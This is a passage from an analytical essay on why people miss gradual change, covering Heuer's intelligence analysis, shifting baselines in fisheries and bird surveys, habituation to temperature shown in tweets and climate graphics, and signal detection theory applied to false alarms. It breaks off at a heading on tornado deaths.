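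Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, applied the result to his own profession in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Like someone shown a blurred picture, an analyst who follows a case from its beginning forms a view when information is thin, then interprets later reports in light of it. A policymaker who first looks at the case a year later, with better information, may see it more accurately. Heuer added that information arriving in small pieces is especially easy to fit into an existing view. No single report is enough to overturn the analyst's view, although all of them together might be.

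Heuer also used a set of drawings in which a man's face gradually turns into the figure of a woman. People who start from the man's end go on seeing a man well after a newcomer would see a woman. He thought this explained why gradual change often goes unnoticed, and why an analyst new to a country sometimes spots what experienced colleagues have missed. As an example, he cited the US intelligence community's review of its work before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which found that analysts had often hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's without reassessing all the evidence.

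The argument is persuasive, but Bruner and Potter's experiment supports only part of it. The objects in their pictures never changed. The evidence improved and people were slow to use it, so the experiment shows how an early guess can interfere with using better evidence. It doesn't show that people miss a real change in what they are watching. The drawings come closer to showing this, because their subject changes.

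Heuer's analyst also makes a different mistake from the people in Hollingworth and Henderson's experiment. Their memory followed the changing scene so readily that they lost the original view, while the analyst is too slow to revise his interpretation as the evidence changes. Heuer's argument therefore mostly describes a fixed belief, which is a rival explanation to recalibration. One person could easily make both mistakes, forgetting how small the camp used to be while still believing, as he did on his first day, that it is only there for training.

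This complicates Heuer's advice about fresh eyes. A new analyst has no old theory about the camp, but he also doesn't remember how it used to look, the same loss of memory that worries ecologists when one generation replaces another. He may see at once that the camp could support an attack without knowing that it has doubled in size, so he also needs the file.

### From twelve seconds to a year

The experiments on slow change lasted 20 seconds or less, and the "stable" memory that Frey and colleagues identified had to last only about a second while a cartoon blocked the view. We don't know whether anything similar happens over a year, and there are good reasons to expect an analyst to do better.

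An analyst, unlike the observers in these experiments, can go back to earlier images. Partway through a pilot study for Simons and colleagues, one woman realised that the changes weren't catching her attention, so she began memorising the colours at the start and closing her eyes until the end. An analyst can make the same comparison without relying on memory by switching directly between January's photograph and June's. This recreates the sudden version of the experiment, in which people found more than nine in ten changes. Astronomers have long used this method. Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930 by flipping between photographs of the same patch of sky taken some days apart.

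An analyst may also know where to look. Observers who attended to the right part of the picture could see it changing, and an analyst can use a list of indicators to identify the parts that matter. If one indicator is the number of tents, he will compare counts, which makes a gradual rise from 60 to 120 easier to notice than a gradual change from yellow to orange.

In other ways the analyst's task is harder. Most of the observers knew that something might change, and nothing else in the scene was changing. Real camps grow and shrink for many harmless reasons, and nobody tells the analyst when a threatening change might be under way.

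For slow change blindness to explain a missed build-up, then, at least three things would have to be true:

1. Each step was small enough to pass for ordinary variation. A brigade that arrives overnight doesn't qualify.
2. The watcher compared each new observation with his memory or with the latest report, and never with an old record.
3. Nobody had asked him to count the thing that was growing.

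The watcher's own reports are the best test for slow change blindness. If he never mentioned growth that the photographs in his files plainly show, it is reasonable to suspect it. If he counted the tents every month and sent the figures to his captain, he saw the change, and there must be another explanation.

Heuer's argument instead requires that the analyst formed his view early, on thin evidence, and that the view was wrong. An experiment could test the rest of the argument by giving two groups of analysts the same file, one in weekly instalments and the other all at once. If Heuer is right, the group that got instalments will hold on to a mistaken first reading for longer. But early readings are sometimes correct, and people remember veterans who missed an attack much better than those who rightly said for years that none was coming.

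## Shifting baselines in fisheries and garden birds

Daniel Pauly, a French fisheries scientist, wrote in 1995 that scientists in his field tend to measure changes against the stock sizes and mix of species at the start of their careers. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have fallen further, and the new scientists take that lower level as their baseline. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome and argued that it had misled his profession.

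Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 30% during each of three scientists' successive careers. Each scientist records a decline that is bad but perhaps not alarming, while the stock loses about two-thirds of its original size. If the third scientist then restores it to the level he first knew, it will be only 49% of what the first one started with, and he will probably consider the job done. Knowledge of the earlier levels disappears as people retire, even though none of the three has forgotten anything.

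Pauly's essay was one page long and rested on anecdotes. One came from a colleague whose grandfather fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s and was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his nets. Pauly wanted fisheries science to treat such stories as evidence. Years later, in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, he still complained that many of his colleagues dismiss information about the past as anecdotal.

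H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, had already noticed the pattern in 1903. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) cites his report on what fishers thought of the supply of Murray cod. Dannevig remarked on how evenly opinion changed with age, from younger men who said the supply was the same as before to older men who said it was falling off.

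### Three generations of fishers

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues measured shifting baselines in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over the previous 60 years. When asked what had once been abundant and was now depleted, old fishers listed five species for every one that young fishers listed, and four fishing sites for every one. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs.

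These differences mostly show that the generations had different experiences. A man who started fishing in 1995 can't have watched a species collapse in 1970. The record catches also call for some caution, because a longer career offers more chances of a record day and fishermen may exaggerate their catches, though either seems unlikely to explain a 25-fold gap.

Pauly's argument also depends on young fishers not knowing what they had missed. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found that few of them appreciated that large species had ever been common or that sites close to shore had been productive, although people who remembered both were still alive.

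The same contrast appeared in Arraial do Cabo, a Brazilian fishing town. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older beach-seine fishers recognised one shark species as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there. This is about as direct a sign of a lowered baseline as an interview can give, because both groups saw that there were few of these sharks but only the beginners thought that was normal.

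*Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea* reports that Italian novices named 2.5 depleted commercial species on average, experienced fishers 3.7 and veterans 5.4. But years of experience accounted for only about 17% of the variation between individuals, so many novices must have known more than some of their elders.

### What would count as proof

Old and young people can disagree about the past for other reasons, so in 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed two conditions for identifying shifting baselines. The environment must have changed, and people's perceptions must fit that change in the way the theory predicts.

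They also distinguish two forms of the syndrome. In generational amnesia, younger people do not learn what older people know about the past environment. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change misremember the past and believe things were always much as they are now. An interviewer who knows how the environment changed can tell the two apart by comparing the answers of different age groups.

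| What happened to the environment | What older people report | What younger people report | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| It declined | A decline | Little or no change | Generational amnesia |
| It declined | Little or no change | Little or no change | Personal amnesia among the old |
| It declined | A decline | The same decline | No syndrome |
| It stayed the same | A decline | No change | The old misremember a better past |

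The first condition matters because of the pattern in the last row, which researchers call memory illusion. Without independent records, an interviewer can't tell whether younger people don't know what the past was like or older people remember it as better than it was.

A fish stock can fall without any shift in baselines. Fishers may know exactly how many fish there used to be and still overfish because their rivals will take whatever they leave. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, Jared Diamond suggests that the most common failure may be not trying to solve a problem that everybody has seen. His example is the Montana mining companies, which knew what a clean river looked like but dumped copper and arsenic into rivers because no state law before 1971 made them clean up.

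### Creeping normality

Diamond uses "creeping normality" to describe how people lose track of a slow trend when yearly swings hide it. He also calls it "creeping normalcy", a phrase he credits to politicians. His main example is global warming. One summer may be three degrees warmer than the last, the next two degrees warmer again and the one after that four degrees cooler, so people take a long time to notice the slow rise. Diamond thinks the medieval Greenlanders had the same difficulty noticing that their climate was getting colder, and the Maya that theirs was getting drier.

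Part of the problem is statistical, not psychological. If a catch falls by 2% a year on average but typically swings by 20% either way because of weather and luck, the chance that it is worse in any given year than the year before is only about 53%. A fisher who compares each season with the last therefore learns almost nothing about the trend, however good his memory. A comparison with a season 20 years earlier would show a drop about nine times out of ten.

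Diamond argues that because each year is only slightly worse than the one before, people gradually lower their standard for what is normal, and decades may pass before anyone realises that things used to be much better.

In *Collapse* (2005), Diamond calls this forgetting landscape amnesia and gives an example from his own life. He spent summers in Montana as a teenager in the 1950s, and when he returned some forty years later, much of the summer snow he remembered on the mountains had gone. Friends who had lived there all along were less aware of the change, which he thought was because they compared each year's snow with that of the previous few years.

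Landscape amnesia in this story is close to what Papworth and colleagues call personal amnesia. Diamond's friends never left, yet they forgot how the landscape used to look. Pauly's idea requires one generation to replace another, and it holds even if every individual has a perfect memory. Someone who returns after a long absence, as Diamond did, can notice the change by comparing the landscape with his memory of it, but a young scientist arriving for the first time can't.

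Writers often treat landscape amnesia and shifting baselines as the same idea. Parker (2015), in *Resources by Amber L. Parker*, summarises landscape amnesia for volunteer naturalists in Virginia as each generation accepting a degraded environment as the status quo. The term is Diamond's, but the argument is Pauly's. Diamond mixes the two ideas as well. When he imagines how the people of Easter Island came to cut down their last big palms, he describes children who can't make sense of their parents' stories about a forest. How quickly a person's sense of normal can change within one lifetime is a separate question, and researchers have measured it best with the weather.

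### Garden birds and the people who count them

Britain is a good place to apply Papworth and colleagues' test because volunteers have counted its birds for decades. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey, Papworth and colleagues asked 330 people how common ten bird species were relative to one another, both at the time of the survey and when the participants were 18. They then compared each person's answers with the national bird counts for the same dates.

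Older people's perceptions matched the counts significantly better than younger people's. Jones and colleagues take this as evidence of generational amnesia. Older people were also more likely to think that three declining species needed conservation action.

The first result is better evidence than most interviews with fishers can offer, because the counts show that the older people weren't merely nostalgic. But age may be a proxy for the ability to recognise the species by sight, which predicted how well people understood the trends even better than age did, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). A young person who can't tell a greenfinch from a chaffinch lacks a baseline rather than having a lowered one. He will be wrong about how common greenfinches used to be, and probably about how common they are now.

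The second result has its own difficulty, since older people might favour conservation for reasons that have nothing to do with remembering more birds.

Jones (2021) later combined the British answers with answers from Finland in her doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*. People who recognised more species or had more years of birdwatching gave more accurate answers about how common the birds were. Accuracy about whether a species was increasing or decreasing varied between species but not with respondents' characteristics. This does not fit well with the theory, which predicts that younger people should judge these trends less accurately.

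For another study in the thesis, Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage bird species in England, monitor them or set targets for them. Participants estimated the current number, the highest past number and the right target for six species on reserves they knew. If baselines shift among managers, those with less experience should remember a lower peak and aim for a lower target. Experience had no significant effect on any of the three estimates. How urgently people wanted to protect a species did vary with experience, though not consistently. For one of the six species, there was a hint of reverse generational amnesia, in which people get used to a recovery and take the higher number as normal.

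A sample of 44 could easily miss a real effect. Jones showed elsewhere in the thesis that a sample covering a narrow range of experience may need up to 45% more people to have the same chance of detecting one. But her calculations for the managers suggest that a larger sample would at most have found differences too small to matter in practice.

This negative result matters because Pauly's original argument was about professionals. Most of the evidence for shifting baselines concerns fishers, farmers and members of the public, who did not set the targets. A likely reason for the difference is that professional bird counters can look up their predecessors' counts, though nobody has tested this. Pauly's fisheries scientists also had records, but those could help only for the period they covered.

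### How much the surveys can show

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, collected 73 studies that compared how people of different ages, or with different amounts of experience, perceive their environment. The studies contained 77 measures, and 64 pointed clearly in one direction or the other. In 55 of those, older people had the higher baseline.

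That is a lopsided score, and it holds across Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas. It is weaker support for Pauly than it appears, for several reasons:

- Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result without regard to its size or statistical significance, because the studies were too different to combine in any other way. A tiny gap counts as much as a huge one.
- They counted studies in which older people reported more change over their lives. Older people would do that in any declining environment, even if they had told their grandchildren everything.
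- The studies scored 2 out of 5 on average for quality, and only half considered any confounding factor, such as gender.
- More than half of the measures concern climate, and only five concern the loss of biodiversity. Three of those five pointed the expected way and the other two were unclear.
- Researchers who look for an age gap in a fishery and don't find one may never publish. Soga and Gaston suspect this themselves, since 22 of the 23 measures on depleted natural resources, mostly fish, came out as predicted.

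They also considered memory illusion, and thought it unlikely to have had much effect because almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. That deterioration shows only that older people were right to report a decline, and they may still have exaggerated it. Most of the studies had no detailed local records to check their reports against.

The most serious gap is that every study in the review interviewed people at a single date. A difference between age groups at one date fits Pauly's account, in which each generation starts with a lower baseline and keeps it. It fits equally well if every generation starts out ignorant and learns from older colleagues by the age of fifty, so that the average baseline never falls. Dannevig's fishers in 1903 could fit either explanation. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions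 again twenty or thirty years later.

Research on how communities use plants has a similar problem. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* reviewed 84 articles and found some sign of the syndrome in 54% of them, but usually in a passing remark by a participant or researcher.

Good evidence shows that young people in some declining fisheries don't know how rich the sea once was, and weaker evidence suggests the same for garden birds. The claim that these lower expectations let the decline continue is mostly theory. In *Shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2018) propose feedback loops in which a degraded environment lowers people's standards, which permits more degradation. The older participants' greater concern for three declining birds is consistent with one step of such a loop, but the managers' targets are not.

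### What has corrected a lowered baseline

The participants in the British bird survey who understood the trends best said they had learned about birds from personal experience or books. Jones and colleagues recommend more contact with local nature and more conversation between generations. Both are sensible, but the survey can't show that either would work, because people who like birds tend to read about them and also pay attention to them.

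In their 2024 review, Soga and Gaston report that educators' attempts to inform people about the environment have often had small, short-lived effects. They consider restoring a place the most direct remedy, because people can then see for themselves what it used to be like, and they have some hope for virtual reality where restoration is too slow. They had no studies that followed people over time, so they could not tell how long a corrected baseline lasts.

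Correcting the official baseline has a better record. Alleway and colleagues describe three cases:

- In southern Australia, people had forgotten that oyster reefs once lined much of the coast, until historical research documented the loss. Governments and private donors then paid for restoration, with more than 40 shellfish reef projects planned across five states by 2023.
- In eastern Australia, researchers reconstructed catches of snapper from up to 60 years before the point at which the official stock assessment had started. Fisheries managers moved the start of their model back in time and added the historical catch rates.
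- In the Baltic, researchers estimated how many cod there were before the Second World War, when fishing was lighter, and managers included the new baselines in their reference points.

Alleway did some of the oyster research, so she is not a neutral judge of what it achieved, and restoration funding can have many causes. Still, the snapper model is hard to dispute. Someone found records of the old catches and put them into the model, so nobody had to persuade a generation of scientists to change what they remembered.

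An older baseline isn't necessarily the right one. Alleway and colleagues warn against imagining a pristine past, which can erase the Indigenous people who managed the land and sea long before surveys began. A baseline can also mislead people when a species recovers, since those who grew up without it may see its return as an invasion. Pre-war estimates can show managers roughly how many cod the Baltic held under light fishing, but the sea may not be able to hold as many today, because the climate, the number of seals and the amount of nutrient pollution have all changed since.

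## How fast unusual weather comes to seem normal

Diamond thought that his friends in Montana compared each year's snow with that of the previous few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues used Americans' Twitter posts to estimate how many past years people use as a baseline when they judge temperature.

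### Two billion tweets

Moore and colleagues collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users sent from known locations in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a tweet as about the weather if it contained a word from a predefined list, and checked 6,000 tweets by hand. They used the number of weather tweets in each county each week to measure how remarkable people found the weather.

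The researchers used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a reference for each county and each week of the year. Some places had warmed since then and others had cooled, and a county's winters might have changed more than its summers. This variation let them compare how people reacted to similar temperatures depending on how warm or cold recent years had been. Their statistical model accounted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, the season and lasting differences between counties.

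People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season. But in counties where the last five years had been warmer than the reference period, they tweeted less about warm weather and more about cold weather. Where recent years had been cooler, the pattern reversed. A shift in what people consider normal explains why tweets about heat fell and tweets about cold rose in the warmer counties, whereas boredom with heat would explain only the fall.

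To find out how quickly people's expectations shift, Moore and colleagues looked at 15 years of temperatures for each county and week. In the coldest quarter of their sample, a week 3 °C below the reference drew extra comment at first, but none after more than five such years in a row. People's expectations were based on the weather two to eight years earlier, and years two to four mattered most. Interest in unusually hot, humid weeks faded even faster, but that estimate is less precise. When the researchers included dry heat, the initial effect was smaller and the uncertainty was large.

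The tweets cover less than three years, so the study compares places with different weather histories and doesn't follow the same people as they get used to a change. Some users had presumably moved to those places recently. People also tweet what they think is worth telling others, which is not quite the same as what they find abnormal. Moore and colleagues estimate that media organisations sent less than 5% of the tweets, but news stories could have prompted many of the others.

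### Less comment, but no better mood

People might stop remarking on cold weeks because they have bought better coats and the cold no longer bothers them. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, using two programs that score how positive or negative the wording is. Mood was worse when already cold weather was unusually cold and when already hot weather was unusually hot and humid. It was still worse after five to ten years of the same unusual temperatures, long after people had stopped commenting on them.

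Moore and colleagues conclude that people's expectations had changed but that they had not adapted to the weather. Failing to find adaptation is weaker than showing that there was none, and word scores are a crude measure of wellbeing. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather* — 

a later study of British social media users — cites research on suicide rates and emergency department visits that also found no adaptation to rising temperatures.

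None of this shows that people became less worried about climate change. Moore and colleagues made only a first attempt at that question, and found that the level of belief in climate change in a county was related to how warm its weather was compared with recent years. But people also base these beliefs on other things, including their politics, as Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out.

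### A baseline that follows the observations

A simple model shows why a baseline that moves this quickly can hide a very large change. After each observation, the observer shifts his baseline a fixed fraction α of the way towards what he has just seen:

new baseline = old baseline + α × (observation − old baseline)

If α is 0, the baseline never moves, and if α is 1, the observer compares everything with the last thing he saw. Statisticians call this way of updating the baseline exponential smoothing.

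Suppose that the temperature, or anything else, rises by a steady amount g each period. Two things then happen to the gap between observation and baseline. The update closes a fraction α of it, and the next rise adds g:

new gap = (1 − α) × old gap + g

The gap stops changing when the amount it loses equals the amount it gains, so that α × gap = g, which gives

gap = g/α

If the gap is smaller than this, it grows, and if it is larger, it shrinks. The total rise does not appear in the formula at all. With g = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the gap settles at 0.5:

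| Periods | Total rise | Baseline | Gap the observer notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.51 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

After thirty periods the total rise is six times the gap, and after three hundred it would be sixty times. An alarm with a fixed baseline would register the whole rise, but the observer in the model reacts only to its speed. If the rise slows from 0.1 to 0.05 per period, the gap shrinks towards 0.25, so conditions seem to him to be improving while they are still getting worse.

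Many threats grow by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. Suppose each observation is r times the last, and call the ratio of observation to baseline R. Each update multiplies the baseline by 1 − α + αR. If that is less than r, the baseline falls behind and R rises. If it is more than r, the baseline catches up and R falls. So R settles where the two are equal:

R = (r − 1 + α)/α

For growth of 10% per period and α = 0.2, R is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. Once the ratio has settled, the observation looks one and a half times normal, however large it has become. If the camp across the border starts with 60 tents and grows by 10% a month, it will have about 1,050 after thirty months, and the soldier's baseline will be about 700.

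A real soldier who saw a thousand tents would probably not think only that the camp was 50% larger than usual. The model is more plausible for temperature, where the changes are small and people rarely have a number in mind.

The model also fits the Twitter results fairly well. With α = 0.2 and yearly observations, the observations in the baseline are five years old on average, which is the middle of Moore and colleagues' range of two to eight years. Under a steady trend, the gap between current weather and any such baseline is the yearly change multiplied by the baseline's average age. If a region warmed by 5 °C in a century, its people would find a typical year at most about 0.25 °C warmer than normal. The main difference is that the model gives the most weight to the latest observation, whereas Moore and colleagues' baseline leaves out the past year.

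Moore and colleagues quantified what Diamond calls creeping normality by applying their estimate of the moving baseline to 40 climate simulations of the United States up to 2100, all assuming very high emissions. The warming was very large compared with the 1981–2010 average but only slightly above zero compared with the moving baseline. In 26% of years, the temperature was below what people would have expected.

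These projections of what people would notice assume that the baseline will keep working the same way for a century, at temperatures outside the range of the data. Climate Central (2019) applied the idea to the winter of 2018–19 and reported that people in 159 of 239 American locations perceived more cold weeks than there had been. That figure also seems to come from a calculation, and a survey would have been a better test.

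### What the model leaves out

The observer in the model has no memory except his baseline. With α = 0.2, something he saw ten periods ago makes up less than 3% of it, whether it was a mild afternoon or a flood that destroyed his house. People remember floods better than the model assumes. Moore and colleagues measured only average temperatures, and they suspect that storms, droughts, wildfires and floods are harder to get used to. A vivid memory of a flood might keep people alert to rising water, or it might make every smaller flood look minor.

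The model also leaves out written records and other people's accounts. In 2020 Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton, interviewed longtime residents and searched newspaper archives to reconstruct the history of ice on the town's Lake Carnegie. She found that skating on the lake had declined steeply over the past century. Grist reports that Princeton's winters have warmed by about 4 °F (2.2 °C) since 1970. Liu said that residents had noticed they could get onto the ice less often but did not necessarily connect this with climate change.

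Some people do notice slow trends in temperature. *On people's perceptions of climate change and its impacts* compares what people in three altitude zones said about their winters with weather records. In the middle zone, the records showed clear warming, and most people said winters had become less cold. In the lowlands, where there was no clear trend, people split almost evenly between colder, less cold and no change. In the highlands, people thought winters were getting colder, but the records there were mixed and partly missing. If the model fully explained how people perceive weather, people in the middle zone should have had trouble noticing decades of warming.

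### Did the lake freeze?

Liu's work on Lake Carnegie led to a series of experiments. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Liu, Jake Snell, Thomas Griffiths and Rachit Dubey tested whether a yes-or-no record of climate change makes a stronger impression than a temperature curve.

In the first experiment, 766 Americans read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. Some saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph showing whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers generated both datasets to have equally strong trends. Participants rated how much climate change had affected the town on a scale from 1 to 10. According to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, the average rating was 7.5 for the lake graph and 6.6 for the temperature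 graph. In a second experiment, with 235 people and real data from five lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

Liu and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the temperature graph about 61% of the time. Grist reports that the effect persisted when the researchers drew a trend line on the temperature graph. People who saw the lake graph also thought that the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen the temperatures.

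A third experiment, with 392 people, suggests a reason. When the researchers asked whether the pattern clearly changed at some point, 73% of those who saw the lake graph said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. In both groups, people who saw such a point thought climate change had affected the town more than those who did not. The researchers call the perceived shift an "illusion" of sudden change because the underlying trend was gradual. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, their account of the work, they acknowledge that emotional connection and lower mental effort could also contribute.

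The researchers say their findings provide a cognitive basis for the boiling frog effect, but the experiments tested something narrower. Participants saw eighty years of data at once and had lived through none of those years, so their baselines had no time to shift. The results show that people judge a record differently depending on how it is graphed, but not that the lake graph would restore a baseline that had already shifted.

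The lake graph raises a question of honesty, because it works partly by giving people a false impression of when the change happened. Dubey told Grist that "we are not hoodwinking people", correctly noting that both graphs reflect the same trend. Jennifer Marlon, who studies climate communication at Yale, sees a use for yes-or-no graphics but warns that they tend to lose complexity. The choice of lake also matters, because one in a much colder place could warm by just as much, still freeze every winter and show no change on the graph.

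No independent team seems to have repeated the lake experiments yet, and there is reason for caution. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) retested three highly cited ways of communicating about climate change with 3,216 participants and found limited evidence that they persuade people.

The closest later test concerns "warming stripes", a popular graphic by the climate scientist Ed Hawkins that shows each year as a coloured band, from dark blue for the coldest to dark red for the hottest. Dubey claimed that his team's study explains why the stripes resonate with people. But the stripes use many shades instead of a yes-or-no record, and their popularity doesn't mean they change minds.

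Dawson, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Stripes?*, showed warming stripes to some of 315 British adults and no graph to others. The stripes made no significant difference to how risky people thought climate change was. People who saw them were slightly less willing to act, averaging 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 6.2 for those who saw no graph. That difference is significant only on a one-sided test, although it also appeared in an analysis that controlled for other factors. Much of it came from people who saw an unfamiliar yellow and purple version, who averaged about 5.4, against 5.9 for those who saw the usual blue and red.

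Seeing the stripes did not improve people's estimates of how much the world has warmed, either. Participants guessed an average of 6.8 °C since 1850 (the true figure is a little over 1 °C), and those who saw the stripes for the first time guessed higher than people who had never seen them. In a second experiment with another 315 adults, Dawson and colleagues added dates and temperatures to the graph. People who saw this version made more accurate estimates and liked it better.

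## Tornado false alarms and the two ways a warning loses its effect

People can come to see warm winters as normal, but they don't get used to tornadoes. They may get used to tornado warnings, though, because about three in four in the United States are false alarms (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*).

A family that has sheltered in the bathroom through three false alarms may ignore the fourth siren. They may now need more evidence before they act, or they may have become worse at judging the evidence. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar, distinguishes these two changes.

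### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the soldier at the border post decides every day whether to report that an attack is coming. There are four possible outcomes:

| | An attack is coming | No attack is coming |
|---|---|---|
| He reports one | Hit | False alarm |
| He reports nothing | Miss | Correct rejection |

His hit rate, H, is the share of attacks he reports. His false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless days on which he reports an attack.

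The theory assumes that each day leaves him with an impression of danger, which can be weak or strong. Harmless days mostly leave weak impressions and the days before an attack mostly leave strong ones. But both kinds vary along a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The soldier therefore needs a cutoff, and he reports an attack whenever his impression is stronger than that. The distance between the averages of the two curves is his sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The position of his cutoff is his criterion, c. Both follow from the two rates:

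d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2.3%) is about −2.

If the soldier reports 84% of attacks, his cutoff lies one standard deviation below the average impression on the eve of an attack. If he raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless days, his cutoff also lies one standard deviation above the average impression on a harmless day. The two averages are therefore two standard deviations apart, so d′ is 2. The criterion, c, is the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between the averages, which here is 0. A positive c means that he demands more evidence than a cutoff at the midpoint would require.

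Suppose that after many harmless drills he reports only half of attacks. The table shows two ways this could happen over 1,000 days, 20 of which come before an attack.

| | At first | He demands more evidence | He tells the days apart less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks reported, out of 20 | 17 (84%) | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| False alarms, out of 980 harmless days | 157 (16%) | 23 (2.3%) | 157 (16%) |
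| Sensitivity, d′ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of his reports that are false | 90% | 70% | 94% |

His captain can tell the two cases apart by counting false alarms, but not by counting missed attacks, because the soldier misses ten either way. If false alarms have become rare too, the soldier can still tell a drill from an attack and has only become harder to convince, so an order to report more readily would help. If they are as common as before, he needs a better telescope or better training, because that order would mostly produce more false alarms.

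In the third column c has also risen to 0.5, although the soldier still reports the same share of harmless days. His cutoff hasn't moved relative to those days, but the average impression before an attack is now closer to the cutoff. This shifts the halfway point from which c is measured. A rise in c is therefore clear evidence of a stricter observer only if d′ has stayed the same.

### How much evidence to demand

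Demanding more evidence can be the right thing to do. The evidence on any given day has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely it is to appear before an attack than on a harmless day. If p is the probability of an attack before the soldier looks at the evidence, he should raise the alarm when the likelihood ratio is at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first factor is the odds against an attack. The second reflects how much worse some errors are than others, with a miss measured by what he loses by not raising the alarm.

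If p is 2%, the odds against an attack are 49 to 1. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, he should raise the alarm only when the likelihood ratio is at least 4.9. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.049, so he should raise the alarm even on evidence that is about twenty times as likely on a harmless day as on the day of an attack.

For an observer whose d′ is 2, the best criterion in the first case is about 0.8. He would catch 58% of attacks and raise a false alarm on just under 4% of harmless days. In the second case, the best criterion is about −1.5, and he would catch more than 99% of attacks but raise a false alarm on 69% of harmless days. Even in the first case, about three-quarters of his alarms would be false because attacks are so rare. The share for American tornado warnings is close to that. A large share of false alarms therefore doesn't by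 itself show that an observer is doing badly.

This formula also shows when it makes sense to grow more sceptical after harmless drills. Suppose the soldier arrives knowing nothing about how often drills turn into attacks. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule puts the chance that the next drill is an attack at 1/(n + 2) after n harmless ones, which is 2% after 48. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio he should require is (n + 1)/10. This is 0.1 before the first drill, 1 after the ninth and 4.9 after the forty-eighth, so he is right to require a ratio almost fifty times as high as when he arrived.

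### When the enemy chooses the number of drills

Laplace's rule assumes that the next drill resembles the earlier ones and that nobody chose the number of drills to influence the soldier. This is reasonable for storms, but an enemy can deliberately hold off through forty warnings so that people will ignore the next one.

Suppose the enemy has to build a field hospital before he attacks, and seeing one makes an attack four times as likely as it would otherwise seem. After forty harmless drills, the soldier demands evidence that makes an attack 4.1 times as likely, so he dismisses the hospital. His mistake is to treat the drills as evidence of peaceful intent. An enemy planning a surprise attack would have held them too, so they hardly distinguish him from one who is only training.

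The soldier is much harder to lull if he believes that a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. The enemy would then need 4,000 harmless drills to have the same effect, which would take 77 years at one a week. But a soldier with that belief would raise the alarm on most days, and his captain might stop listening.

Drills can also reduce sensitivity. The more closely they resemble preparations for a real attack, the less the evidence on a drill day differs from the evidence on an attack day. If d′ falls from 2 to 1 and the soldier still rightly demands a ratio of 4.9, he will catch only 14% of attacks instead of 58%. An enemy who holds many realistic drills therefore gains twice, because the soldier demands stronger evidence before raising the alarm and is less able to tell an attack from a drill.

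The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote the best-known treatment of the effect, *Cry Wolf* (1984). He considered false alarms an offensive weapon because even a few, deliberate or not, can leave people less prepared for the real danger.

### Threats of an electric shock

Breznitz studied the effect by threatening volunteers with an electric shock, calling it off and then threatening them again. People were less afraid the second time. In some of the experiments, volunteers could also protect themselves during a three-minute warning given in three stages. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first stage began. If people outside the laboratory behave the same way, a more urgent second warning may do little to persuade those who dismissed the first.

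The experiments show that cancelled threats can weaken fear, but volunteers in a laboratory may reasonably suspect that the experimenter won't hurt them. A cancelled shock could confirm that suspicion in a way that a tornado missing the house doesn't. Many researchers who looked for the effect in real disasters did not find it. Studies of hurricanes in the 1990s, for example, found that people who had evacuated unnecessarily were mostly willing to evacuate again.

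### Tornado deaths

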